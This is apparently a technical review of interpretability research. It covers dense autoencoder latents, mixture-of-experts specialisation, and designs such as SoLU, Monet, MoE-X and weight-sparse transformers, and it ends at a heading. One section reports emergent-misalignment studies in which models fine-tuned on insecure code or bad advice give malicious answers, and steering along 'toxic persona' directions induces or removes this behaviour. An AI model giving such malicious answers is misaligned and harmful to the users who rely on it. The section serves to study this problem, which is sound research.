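A latent that is active everywhere doesn't necessarily stand for the same thing everywhere. If it hardly varies, it adds almost the same vector to every reconstruction and represents no concept. Other dense latents may track a quantity that every token has, such as its position in the text. An autoencoder could represent such a quantity with two opposite latents, one for values above the average and one for values below, each active on about half the tokens. A dense latent could also collect whatever the sparser latents fail to reconstruct, in which case its meaning would vary with context.

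The natural check is whether changes in the latent's value predict the same property in code, letters and fiction, and whether changing that value has the same effect in each. How often the latent is active doesn't answer either question.

### Bad advice and broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A shared direction would explain it, because training the model to behave badly on one subject would strengthen a direction for bad behaviour that it uses on every subject.

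Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such directions (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to compare each copy with the original. From the 1,000 latents whose activity increased most, they picked the ten with the strongest effect when used for steering.

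The most effective latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned copies behave better. The size of the increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the well-behaved ones. The researchers had ranked latents by their average increase in activity across nine misaligned models, which could favour latents that those models share, but they report that a single model was enough to find the most relevant ones.

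In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering with single latents made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models nearly back to its original level.

A general direction for misbehaviour is at most part of the explanation for emergent misalignment. Several of the other nine latents that Wang and colleagues found concerned sarcasm, and the ten directions were related but not equivalent. Different datasets activated different combinations of them. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents, subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement, and insecure code had the most distinctive pattern. Adding the toxic persona direction increased illegal recommendations but not factual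 errors. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other latents become less active after such training. Restoring them realigned the models, but suppressing many of them in the original model did little to misalign it.

#### One direction from separately trained models

Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether directions are shared. They fine-tuned copies of one model on different narrow datasets and computed, for each copy, the average difference between its activation vectors for misaligned and aligned behaviour. Nadaf (2026) summarises the results in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The copies' directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one copy's direction throughout the network reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same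 direction from copies trained on other data reduced their misaligned answers by 78% and 90%.

This avoids the problem with joint probes, because the direction was found in one model and worked in others. But all the models began as copies of the same model and were then trained differently, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models would share the direction.

Nadaf asked whether the structure existed before the harmful training. The experiment used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and four domains: medicine, finance, sport and code. The model read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activation vectors gave four directions per domain. The subspaces spanned by these directions were typically about 45° apart between domains, far closer than chance but far from identical.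 For the contrast between a formal and a casual style, the subspaces were only about 25° apart, so some of the overlap may come from using similar descriptions of the speaker in every domain.

Removing the common subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the common subspace to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%. But removing it only after fine-tuning eliminated just 36% of the misalignment. Removing it during fine-tuning also prevented the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. The model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless character at all, which would be a broader change than losing a misalignment direction.

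The components that write these directions may also be shared. The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ranked 368 heads in three copies of a small Qwen model, one fine-tuned on bad medical advice, one on bad financial advice and one on bad sports advice. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring the original outputs of each copy's top five heads cut misaligned answers from 39–51% to 11–23%, though this test used only nine prompts. The researchers also estimated every copy's direction from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical copy, which would make the three directions look more alike.

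#### Overlap as a rival explanation

Nadaf describes another explanation, by Minegishi and colleagues, that does not require a shared direction. If features for different kinds of bad behaviour have overlapping directions, strengthening one during training also strengthens those that overlap with it. The bad behaviour would then spread from subject to subject through this interference.

A cosine similarity of 0.8 is consistent with either one shared direction or two distinct features that overlap. Removing one direction from another at that similarity leaves the second with 60% of its length, so two distinct features could still lose much of their effect together. Even a large fall in misaligned answers doesn't show that the direction is shared, because behaviour may change sharply once a feature drops below some threshold. If the features only overlap, misbehaviour should spread unevenly,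 with more of it on subjects whose features lie closer to the trained one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found uneven misalignment across questions, and moderate to high overlap between the changes in activation vectors on training prompts and on unrelated ones. But a shared direction could also have uneven effects if some questions give a model more opportunity to misbehave.

Whether training uses an existing direction also depends on the training method. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared full fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. When trained on the same insecure code, the model became broadly misaligned with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. On the study's first set of test prompts, LoRA moved activation vectors towards the misalignment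 direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away. On an independent set, both methods moved them away, and full fine-tuning moved them further.

Even the behaviour is less regular than the early results suggested. Nadaf cites a replication in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across random seeds. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that a model's apparent resistance to being misaligned a second time disappeared once they matched the good and bad answers for length. Similar artefacts could make directions from different datasets look alike, particularly if language models generated them all in the same way. Independently written datasets, with harmless versions matched for length and style, would better show how much of the common direction concerns misbehaviour.

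## What the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in

Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts. Recording which tokens go to which expert is an easy way to look for specialisation, but researchers who have done so disagree about what the experts do. Some describe experts with narrow functions, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas, while others describe single experts that handle subjects as varied as bruises, brand names and electronic components.

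### How a token reaches its experts

A mixture-of-experts layer receives the same activation vector $h$ as an ordinary feed-forward layer would. Its router has one direction $r_i$ for each of the layer's $N$ experts. The router takes the dot product of $h$ with each direction to get a score, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$s_i = r_i \cdot h, \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

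The layer selects the $k$ experts with the highest weights, runs only those, and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i\,E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i(h)$ is the output of expert $i$, which is a small feed-forward network with its own neurons.

Suppose a layer has four experts, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $k$ is 2, the layer runs the first two experts and adds 0.64 times the first output and 0.24 times the second to the residual stream. Some models first rescale the selected weights so that they add up to one. Some models have shared experts, which process every token.

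Routing sparsity is $k/N$, the fraction of a layer's experts that process each token, so a lower number means sparser routing. It is 0.25 in Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8), 0.125 in both OLMoE-1B-7B (8 of 64) and gpt-oss-20b (4 of 32), and about 0.06 in Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128). It is also the share of tokens that an average expert processes. An average OLMoE expert processes one token in eight, which would be a lot if each expert had one narrow job.

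### The load-balancing loss

Without any correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then receive most of the training and improve, so the router sends them even more. Uneven use also slows training, because the experts usually run on different machines. Developers therefore add a load-balancing loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the share of selections that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is that expert's average weight before selection. The loss is 1 when the router uses all experts equally. If a layer with four experts sent every token to the same one with a weight near 1, the loss would be close to 4. Training can't adjust $f_i$ directly, because it is a count, but it can lower $P_i$ for the experts that the router selects too often.

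The effect depends on which tokens the averages cover. Many training systems calculate them separately for each micro-batch, a few passages that one device processes together. These passages often come from one source. If they are all code, the loss pushes the router to spread code evenly over every expert, so no expert can specialise in it.

*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared balancing the load across experts within each micro-batch with balancing it over a much larger and more varied batch. With micro-batches, no expert processed more than 15% of the code or mathematics tokens, and the experts' shares were similar across subjects. With the larger batch, many experts processed over 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text also shared heavily used experts, few of which were heavily used for code.

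The larger batch also improved prediction. In one set of models, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 8.17 to 8.04. To test whether the variety or the number of tokens was responsible, the researchers calculated the averages on only as many tokens as a micro-batch contains, but drew them at random from the whole batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so the improvement came from the variety.

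The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also reports that, in models with 16 billion parameters, experts specialised more by subject when load balancing applied to the whole batch instead of each sequence. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the scope of balancing as part of the training objective. Experts in two models with the same architecture may therefore specialise differently if developers average expert load over each sequence in one model and over the whole batch in the other.

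### Subjects, words, tasks or unrelated bundles

Researchers have proposed four main accounts of what experts specialise in:

- **Subjects:** an expert handles a broad domain, such as medicine or law.
- **Kinds of token:** an expert handles certain words or parts of speech, such as prepositions, whatever the text is about.
- **Narrow tasks:** an expert performs a specific operation, such as completing place names.
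- **Unrelated bundles:** an expert handles many fine-grained features with little in common.

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, call the first account the domain specialisation hypothesis and the last the superposed specialisation hypothesis. "Superposed" is an analogy here, meaning that unrelated features share an expert, not that their directions overlap.

The evidence that experts specialise by subject is mixed. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) measured whether each expert received more weight on Hebrew or on English. In a Qwen model, 56% of experts favoured one of the languages, compared with 27% in a Nemotron model. But an expert counted as favouring a language if the relative difference was above 0.1, so it might still process plenty of the other language.

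Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub, ArXiv and PubMed, through gpt-oss-20b. A few experts processed much more of one source than its share of the text would predict, but most processed each source roughly in proportion to its share. This is evidence against the idea that most experts in this model specialise in broad subjects, at least if the sources correspond to subjects.

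Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, listed the most heavily used experts for nine subject areas in three models. For each pair of lists, they divided the number of experts on both by the number on either, and the average was about 0.87. They call the experts common to the lists a "standing committee". But they recorded routing at the last token by default, and multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, so some of the overlap may come from the question format.

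Words alone don't explain routing either. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. In the first layer, the model sent the word to mostly the same experts in both contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where activation vectors depend more on the surrounding text.

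### Experts in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added experts to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses artificial features into a few dimensions and rebuilds them. Each expert has its own matrix $W^e$ and constants $b^e$, and rebuilds the input $x$ as

$$\hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\bigl((W^e)^{\top} W^e x + b^e\bigr)$$

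A router selects experts based on the features, and the model outputs a weighted sum of the selected experts' reconstructions. Two features can interfere only inside an expert that represents both, so sending them to different experts removes the interference.

The researchers compared networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. One was dense, meaning it used all 20 dimensions on every input. The others divided the dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. To measure superposition, the researchers added the squared lengths of the feature directions and divided by the number of dimensions, weighting each expert by how often the router used it. The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as the number of experts grew.

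The dense network still had the lowest error at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap shrank with more experts. Part of the gap is expected because the mixture-of-experts networks used only four or five dimensions per input. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduced overlap to sparser routing, but $k/N$ stayed between 0.2 and 0.25 in this experiment. The number of experts and the size of each did change, so they are the more direct explanation.

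The researchers also looked for the abrupt boundaries that Elhage and colleagues had found between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension. In tiny dense networks with two or three features, the boundaries were as sharp as before. With two or three experts, they became gradual, and outcomes were mixed at intermediate levels of feature sparsity, possibly because several strategies have nearly equal losses there. But training was also less stable with experts, so some of the blurring may come from networks that failed to reach their best solution, even though the researchers kept the best of ten runs for each setting.

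What each expert specialised in depended heavily on how its router was initialised. Experts initially assigned one feature each ended up representing that feature without overlap. Experts initially assigned random groups of five features cleanly represented only the most important feature or features in their group. In larger networks with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature cleanly.

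The experiments support the idea that experts reduce overlap between directions. They can't show whether experts group related features together, because the toy features were independent, so no pair was more closely related than any other.

### Evidence for narrow tasks

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) asked whether the same reduction occurs in real language models. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how well a few neurons can detect a concept. (Here $k$ is the number of neurons, not selected experts.) For each neuron, they calculated the difference between its average activation on examples with the concept and on examples without it. They kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on those alone. If one neuron detects a concept almost as well as 64, the network probably has a neuron for that concept.

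The researchers tested six dense and six mixture-of-experts models on 58 concepts, including parts of speech, features of computer code, parts of mathematical formulas and properties such as capital letters. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples, and trained probes with 1 to 64 neurons on every layer or expert. They reported the best result in each model.

The best experts often came close to their highest scores with a single neuron, while dense models usually needed more. The gap between the two was largest with one neuron, and models with sparser routing did better. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many total parameters but uses about seven times as many per token. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing, not having more parameters, makes neurons less polysemantic.

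They then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they found the passages in which it added the largest vector to the residual stream, measured by $g_i\,\lVert E_i(h)\rVert$. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the words the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence description. A second model used the description to separate ten more of the expert's passages from ten belonging to other experts. Most F1 scores were above 0.8.

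Many of the labels described narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another completed terms from role-playing games, and a Qwen expert responded to Iranian provinces, counties and districts. Some experts looked more like subject specialists, such as one for patents and legal text.

To check that the experts affected the output, the researchers wrote new prompts from the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. On most prompts, the labelled expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Since the layer runs only eight experts per token, this shows little more than that the router selected the labelled expert. The cases where that expert contributed more than any other are better evidence. As a control, the router left an expert out about 80% of the time on prompts written for other experts. This adds little, because a router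 that used all experts equally would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time.

Herbst and colleagues also tried to determine whether experts specialise in subjects or tasks. They divided the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's promoted words differed from the layer average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they took as evidence for narrow tasks. However, such a measure normally rises as the clusters get finer, because splitting a cluster can reveal differences but can't hide any. The ten broad clusters also didn't correspond well to subjects. One consisted of word fragments such as "analys" and "synth".

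### Evidence for unrelated bundles

Lasy and colleagues studied what makes the router select an expert. They noted that text contains far more fine-grained topics and patterns than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. If experts specialise in subjects, the "micro-domains" each one handles should be related.

In one study, sparse autoencoder latents stood in for micro-domains. For each expert, a classifier used the active latents to predict whether the router would select that expert. In the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.30 for a method that used only the current token and 0.59 for one that used the largest entries of the activation vector. The result depended on the autoencoder. In layer 16, where reconstruction was worst, the latents scored only 0.44 and the entries of the activation vector did better.

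The classifiers also needed many latents. In layer 20, the score was 0.28 with one active latent per token and 0.79 with 128. This suggests that routing depends on many features, though the autoencoder may have split one broader feature into several of these latents.

For the main test, the researchers estimated how much each latent helped an expert's score exceed the selection threshold. They took the 20 latents that helped each expert most, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions of all the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 latents fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. If an expert specialised in a single coherent domain, its latents should all fall into one cluster, while random assignment to 50 equal clusters would spread them across about 16.6.

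The experts are clearly not confined to one cluster, but neither one cluster nor 16.6 is quite a fair benchmark. With 50 clusters, anatomy, diseases and surgery might each have their own, so a purely medical expert could have latents in several. Random assignment could give fewer than 16.6 clusters if some clusters are much larger than others. For example, if ten large clusters held 80% of the latents and forty small ones held the rest, 20 random latents would fall into about 12 clusters. Shuffling the real latents between experts would give a better baseline.

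The selection rule may also have scattered related latents across experts. Lasy and colleagues assigned each latent to at most one expert, although gpt-oss-20b sends every token to four experts. If several experts respond to medical text, the rule divides the medical latents among them, and the rest of each expert's list is made up of other latents. Clustering by meaning could also hide a shared task. For example, an expert that closes brackets in code, formulas and legal citations would appear to cover three subjects. The researchers leave open whether an expert's inputs have similar meanings or only need similar processing.

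A language model described each expert using the same approach. For each one, it read passages for 45 latents, some where the latent was active and the router selected the expert, and others where the latent was active but the router did not select the expert. It described one expert as specialising in injuries, technical notation, the ends of brand names, and components such as diodes.

Another model used each description to try to identify passages containing tokens that the router had sent to the expert. On gpt-oss-20b the average score was 0.49, compared with 0.38 for Herbst and colleagues' method and 0.30 for a list of common tokens. On OLMoE the scores were 0.60, 0.31 and 0.34. Descriptions written from ordinary passages, without latents, scored 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the latents accounted for some of the improvement. Even with latents, the descriptions left much of that model's routing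 unexplained.

### Choosing the best of many experts

One study found clean neurons and coherent experts, while the other found experts with many unrelated roles. Part of this apparent conflict may come from how Herbst and colleagues compared models.

Reporting the best result favours models with more candidates, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good detector for any given concept, even if the typical neuron is no more selective. OLMoE has 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers), while OLMo-7B has 32 feed-forward layers. OLMoE also has about 1.05 million expert neurons, three times as many as OLMo-7B has in its feed-forward layers.

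Luck could add to the experts' measured advantage over dense layers. An average OLMoE expert receives only about one in eight of the 5,000 tokens, and the researchers set aside three quarters of those for training, which leaves about 156 for testing. If 64 experts each had a true accuracy of 85%, the luckiest would score about 92% on a test of that size. The luckiest of 32 dense layers with the same true accuracy, each tested on 1,250 tokens, would score about 87%. This bias arises if the same test tokens are used both to choose the best expert and to measure its accuracy. Choosing the expert on a separate set of tokens would remove it.

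Probing only the tokens that reach an expert creates another problem, because the router has already partly separated the positive examples from the negative ones. Suppose an expert receives 40% of the 2,500 positive examples and 5% of the 2,500 negative ones, or 1,000 and 125 tokens. A probe that always predicts "positive" then has an F1 score of 0.94 without using any neuron, even though the expert never receives 60% of the positive examples. Choosing the best-scoring expert for each concept would tend to select experts like this.

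Herbst and colleagues deliberately restricted the tokens to study how an expert represents what it receives. That is a reasonable question, but the restriction gives experts an advantage over dense layers. Balancing the positive and negative examples again after routing, or comparing each probe with the router alone, would make the comparison fairer.

These problems could also explain why sparser models did better. Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, so each Qwen expert receives a smaller share of the tokens. The probing results are therefore weak evidence that sparse routing itself makes neurons cleaner. Tigges and colleagues provide better evidence that experts contain clean neurons, because they used causal tracing and did not choose the best neuron for each concept.

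### Large outputs and ordinary selections

The labels also describe different events. Herbst and colleagues took both their examples and their test passages from the 40 passages, out of roughly 62,500, in which an expert's output was largest. Lasy and colleagues tested whether a description could identify passages containing any token that the router had sent to the expert, however small the expert's output.

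| | Herbst and colleagues | Lasy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Recognising an expert's largest outputs | Recognising when the router selects an expert |
| Positive examples | 10 of 20 | 15 of 100 |
| F1 score for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Herbst and colleagues' method on OLMoE | Mostly above 0.8 | 0.31 on average |

The second test also has more negative examples and stricter instructions for the scoring model, which make it even harder. The scores of 0.8 on the first test and 0.31 on the second therefore don't contradict each other. On the second test, 19% of the OLMoE descriptions were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

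The tokens an expert receives and its largest outputs can point to different specialities, as they do for the role-playing-game expert. According to Herbst and colleagues, the router mostly sends it common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but the expert's largest outputs come just before game terms, and it makes words such as "raid" and "spell" more likely. Someone who looked only at its largest outputs would call it a game expert and miss that most of its tokens are connecting words.

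A useful test would group all the tokens an expert receives by the size of the expert's output, then check both kinds of description on each group. If the narrow labels fail only where outputs are tiny, they still describe most of what the expert contributes, but if they also fail on moderately large outputs, the expert has other functions.

Both studies also used existing text rather than text the models wrote. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the late layers of gpt-oss-20b selected nearly the same experts for a difficult exam question and an article about Wimbledon. The selection diverged once the model began answering the question. Descriptions of experts based on what a model reads may therefore poorly describe what those experts do while it writes.

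### Clean neurons inside mixed experts

An expert can have several unrelated roles even if every neuron inside it has only one. Suppose "bruise" and "diode" have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$, at right angles and of length one, and the router's direction for one expert is

$$r = d_1 + d_2$$

The expert's score is 1 for each of the activation vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$. If every other expert scores lower, the router sends both vectors to this expert, where one neuron could respond to $d_1$ and another to $d_2$. Both neurons would be monosemantic and their directions wouldn't overlap, but the expert would handle both injuries and electronics. An OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, so it could have many such roles.

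Herbst and colleagues argue that an expert made of clean neurons should be coherent as a whole. This follows only if the router sends the expert related tokens, and Lasy and colleagues dispute that it does. The reverse inference also fails, because finding that an expert has many roles is no evidence about whether its neurons are polysemantic.

Like specialised neurons, different experts can also add the same direction to the residual stream, so specialised routing doesn't rule out a shared direction.

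### Why training might produce mixed experts

One reason to expect an expert to handle a bundle of unrelated features, according to Lasy and colleagues, is that features interfere less if they are rarely active together, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Bruises and diodes seldom occur together, so one expert could process both with the same neurons and little interference. Two medical features would interfere more often because they are more likely to occur together.

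However, interference depends on which features are active on the same token. Features for anatomy and surgery may both be active in one article, but on different words. Related features might also need similar processing, so putting them in the same expert could save neurons. The argument shows that an expert can handle unrelated features with little interference, but not that unrelated features are better than related ones.

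The router's own arithmetic favours some grouping by similarity. Let $R$ be the matrix whose rows are the router's directions. For any two activation vectors $h$ and $h'$,

$$\lVert Rh - Rh' \rVert \le \lVert R \rVert\,\lVert h - h' \rVert$$

where $\lVert R \rVert$ is the most that $R$ can stretch a vector. Very similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, although very different vectors may get similar scores too. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this pattern in five models. It fits experts that handle several tight groups of inputs with little connection between the groups. It also fits the finding that an expert's latents fall into more than one cluster but fewer than the random estimate.

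The other reason is load balancing. If the balancing loss applies to a few passages at a time, a passage about medicine has to use all the experts about equally, so no expert can specialise in medicine. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick proved, for a simplified version of the loss, that balancing makes the router ignore any direction common to all the activation vectors in a batch. If every passage in the batch is medical, that direction would include whatever marks them as medical.

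This is a good argument against subject experts, but experts could still specialise coherently in kinds of token. An expert for commas or prepositions would have tokens to process in every passage, as the account based on kinds of token predicts. An expert for closing LaTeX brackets would have to process other tokens too, because strict balancing would send it about one token in eight even in a novel. Strict balancing therefore favours experts with either a single function needed in all text or a set of functions that together cover every kind of text.

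The argument also applies only to models whose developers balanced experts over small groups of passages. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) reports that OLMoE was one of these, while Lasy and colleagues note that OpenAI has not published the batch size for gpt-oss. Balancing over larger batches weakens the pressure. The EMO model's training goes further by limiting each document to a pool of experts, and groups of experts for subjects such as mathematics and code emerge. With only a quarter of its experts, the model lost about 1 percentage point on subject tests, while an ordinary model lost about 10.

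Some bundles may result from chance early in training. In the toy model, the features that an expert represented depended on how its router was initialised. In language models, Qiu and colleagues found that switching to the larger balancing batch a tenth of the way through training helped, but less than using it from the beginning, which suggests that some routing choices had already become hard to change.

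Researchers could test these explanations directly with Qiu and colleagues' paired models. If narrow load balancing causes mixed experts, the latents that predict an expert's selection should fall into fewer clusters in the model with the larger balancing batch. If interference or accidents early in training matter more, the number of clusters should be about the same in both models.

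## Networks designed to keep features apart

Researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to study a network after training. Some researchers instead change the architecture or the training so that the network's parts specialise. Most of their designs assume that a network stores features in overlapping directions because it has too few units to represent each feature separately. If so, a network with more units, only a few of them active at once, should have less overlap and more specialised units.

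### SoLU

An early attempt changed only the nonlinearity in the feed-forward layers. In 2022, Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units* introduced the function

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

where $x$ is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. SoLU multiplies each input by its softmax weight, so strong inputs suppress weak ones. With four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length as a vector, but each becomes only 0.5. A feature on one neuron gets through almost unchanged, while a feature spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its length.

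In blinded experiments, SoLU substantially increased the share of neurons that responded to something people could put into words, with little or no loss in performance. But the researchers found evidence that it may have made some features clearer by "hiding" others. In the example, the spread-out pattern shrinks but doesn't disappear, so a later step that amplifies small values could still use it, even though someone who looked only at the most active neurons would miss it.

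### Very many small experts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, gave each layer 262,144 experts, far more than ordinary mixture-of-experts models have. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so Monet builds each expert from two halves. In one version, a layer has 512 first halves, which contain the neurons, and 512 second halves, which turn the neurons' activations into an output. Expert $(i, j)$ computes

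$$E_{ij}(h) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i h + b_i) + c_j$$

where $U_i$ and $b_i$ belong to the first half and $V_j$ and $c_j$ to the second. This resembles the composed code for coloured shapes: 1,024 parts produce 512 × 512 combinations. It also means that an expert can be narrow while its neurons are not, because each first half belongs to 512 different experts. Another version splits experts into left and right halves instead.

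Some of the experts look very specific, such as one that responds to chemical formulas and another that responds to US states. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". Park and colleagues picked these examples, so their removal experiments are better evidence. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability for that subject was at least twice as high as for any other. Then they removed one subject's experts at a time and tested the model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On average over 14 subjects, accuracy fell by about 2.7 percentage points in the target subject and 0.2 points in the others.

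The selectivity is impressive, but the 1.4-billion-parameter Monet models scored only 34 to 35% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. A fall of 2.7 points therefore leaves most of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing specialised neurons from a dense Llama model reduced performance on other subjects more, but Park and colleagues removed about 6% of its neurons per subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

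The results were clearer for a version trained on code. Removing the experts for one programming language reduced the share of problems solved within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points in that language, but by less than 2 points on average in the others. The model also used one expert for text strings in several programming languages, so it had both specialised and shared experts.

Monet's better version scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below dense models of similar total size, averaged over eight benchmarks. When the prompts included five worked examples, the gap was 0.7 to 1.7 points.

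### Wide layers with few active neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, started from the fact that a mixture-of-experts layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer containing the neurons of all the experts, with those of unselected experts set to zero. Inside a selected expert, however, most neurons are usually active to some degree. Their design, MoE-X, therefore uses ReLU in the experts, and its router gives higher scores to experts that will have few active neurons.

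To avoid running every expert first, the router estimates the number of active neurons in expert $j$ as

$$n_j \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $D$ is the number of neurons in the expert, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the estimated mean and standard deviation of their inputs. $\Phi$ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. With 2,048 neurons and a mean of zero, the router expects 1,024 to be active. If the mean is one standard deviation below zero, it expects about 325.

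Yang and colleagues tested the design on models trained to predict chess moves, because the true state of the board is known. For each fact about the board, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores to get the "coverage". The "reconstruction" score measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons together.

| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
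|---|---|---|
| Dense, GPT-2 style | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense with ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense with SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, first and second halves | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Monet, left and right halves | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Using experts accounts for nearly all the gain in coverage. Adding ReLU to the experts accounts for most of the further gain in reconstruction, which reached 0.829 even with an ordinary router. But ReLU without experts made both scores worse, so sparse activity alone didn't produce cleaner neurons here.

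The comparison also favours wide models. The ordinary mixture of experts and MoE-X each had 16,384 neurons from which to pick the best detector, while the dense models had 4,096. The probing experiments of Herbst and colleagues have the same problem.

SoLU and Monet did worse than the ordinary dense model. Yang and colleagues suspect that Monet's experts cannot specialise independently because the router scores them through shared components. These results suggest that a design can appear to keep features apart on one test but not on another. They don't overturn the removal results, because Yang and colleagues were testing competitors to their own design on one small task.

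On ordinary text, the small MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.4, which was worse than an ordinary mixture of experts (18.4) but better than GPT-2 Small (22.8). At medium size, MoE-X was slightly better than the ordinary mixture, at 14.8 against 15.4. The advantage over GPT-2 Small is less meaningful because the small MoE-X uses 180 million parameters per token and GPT-2 Small uses 124 million. Automatic labels for the small MoE-X's neurons were about as accurate as labels for autoencoder latents from GPT-2 Small.

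### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections between units. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until the sparsest models had about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

Limiting the number of nonzero weights gives more reason to think that individual entries of the residual stream have their own meanings. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but here it would turn many of the zeros into nonzero weights and break the limit.

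Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it with every other unit held at its average value. At the same task loss, circuits in sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for closing a quotation has only nine connections. One neuron is active on both single and double opening quotation marks. A second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. That value determines which closing mark the model writes.

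A small circuit can perform a task without being the one the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits misrepresent the model's computations. The search rewards any set of units that performs the task, so it could find a set that works differently once the rest of the network is frozen. Gao and colleagues showed that deleting a circuit from the full model badly damages performance, but this proves only that the full model relies on the circuit's units.

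The researchers' best evidence of faithfulness comes from a circuit that tracks nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. If the full model works this way, a long nested list should dilute the average and make the model treat the list as flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

#### What single weights do

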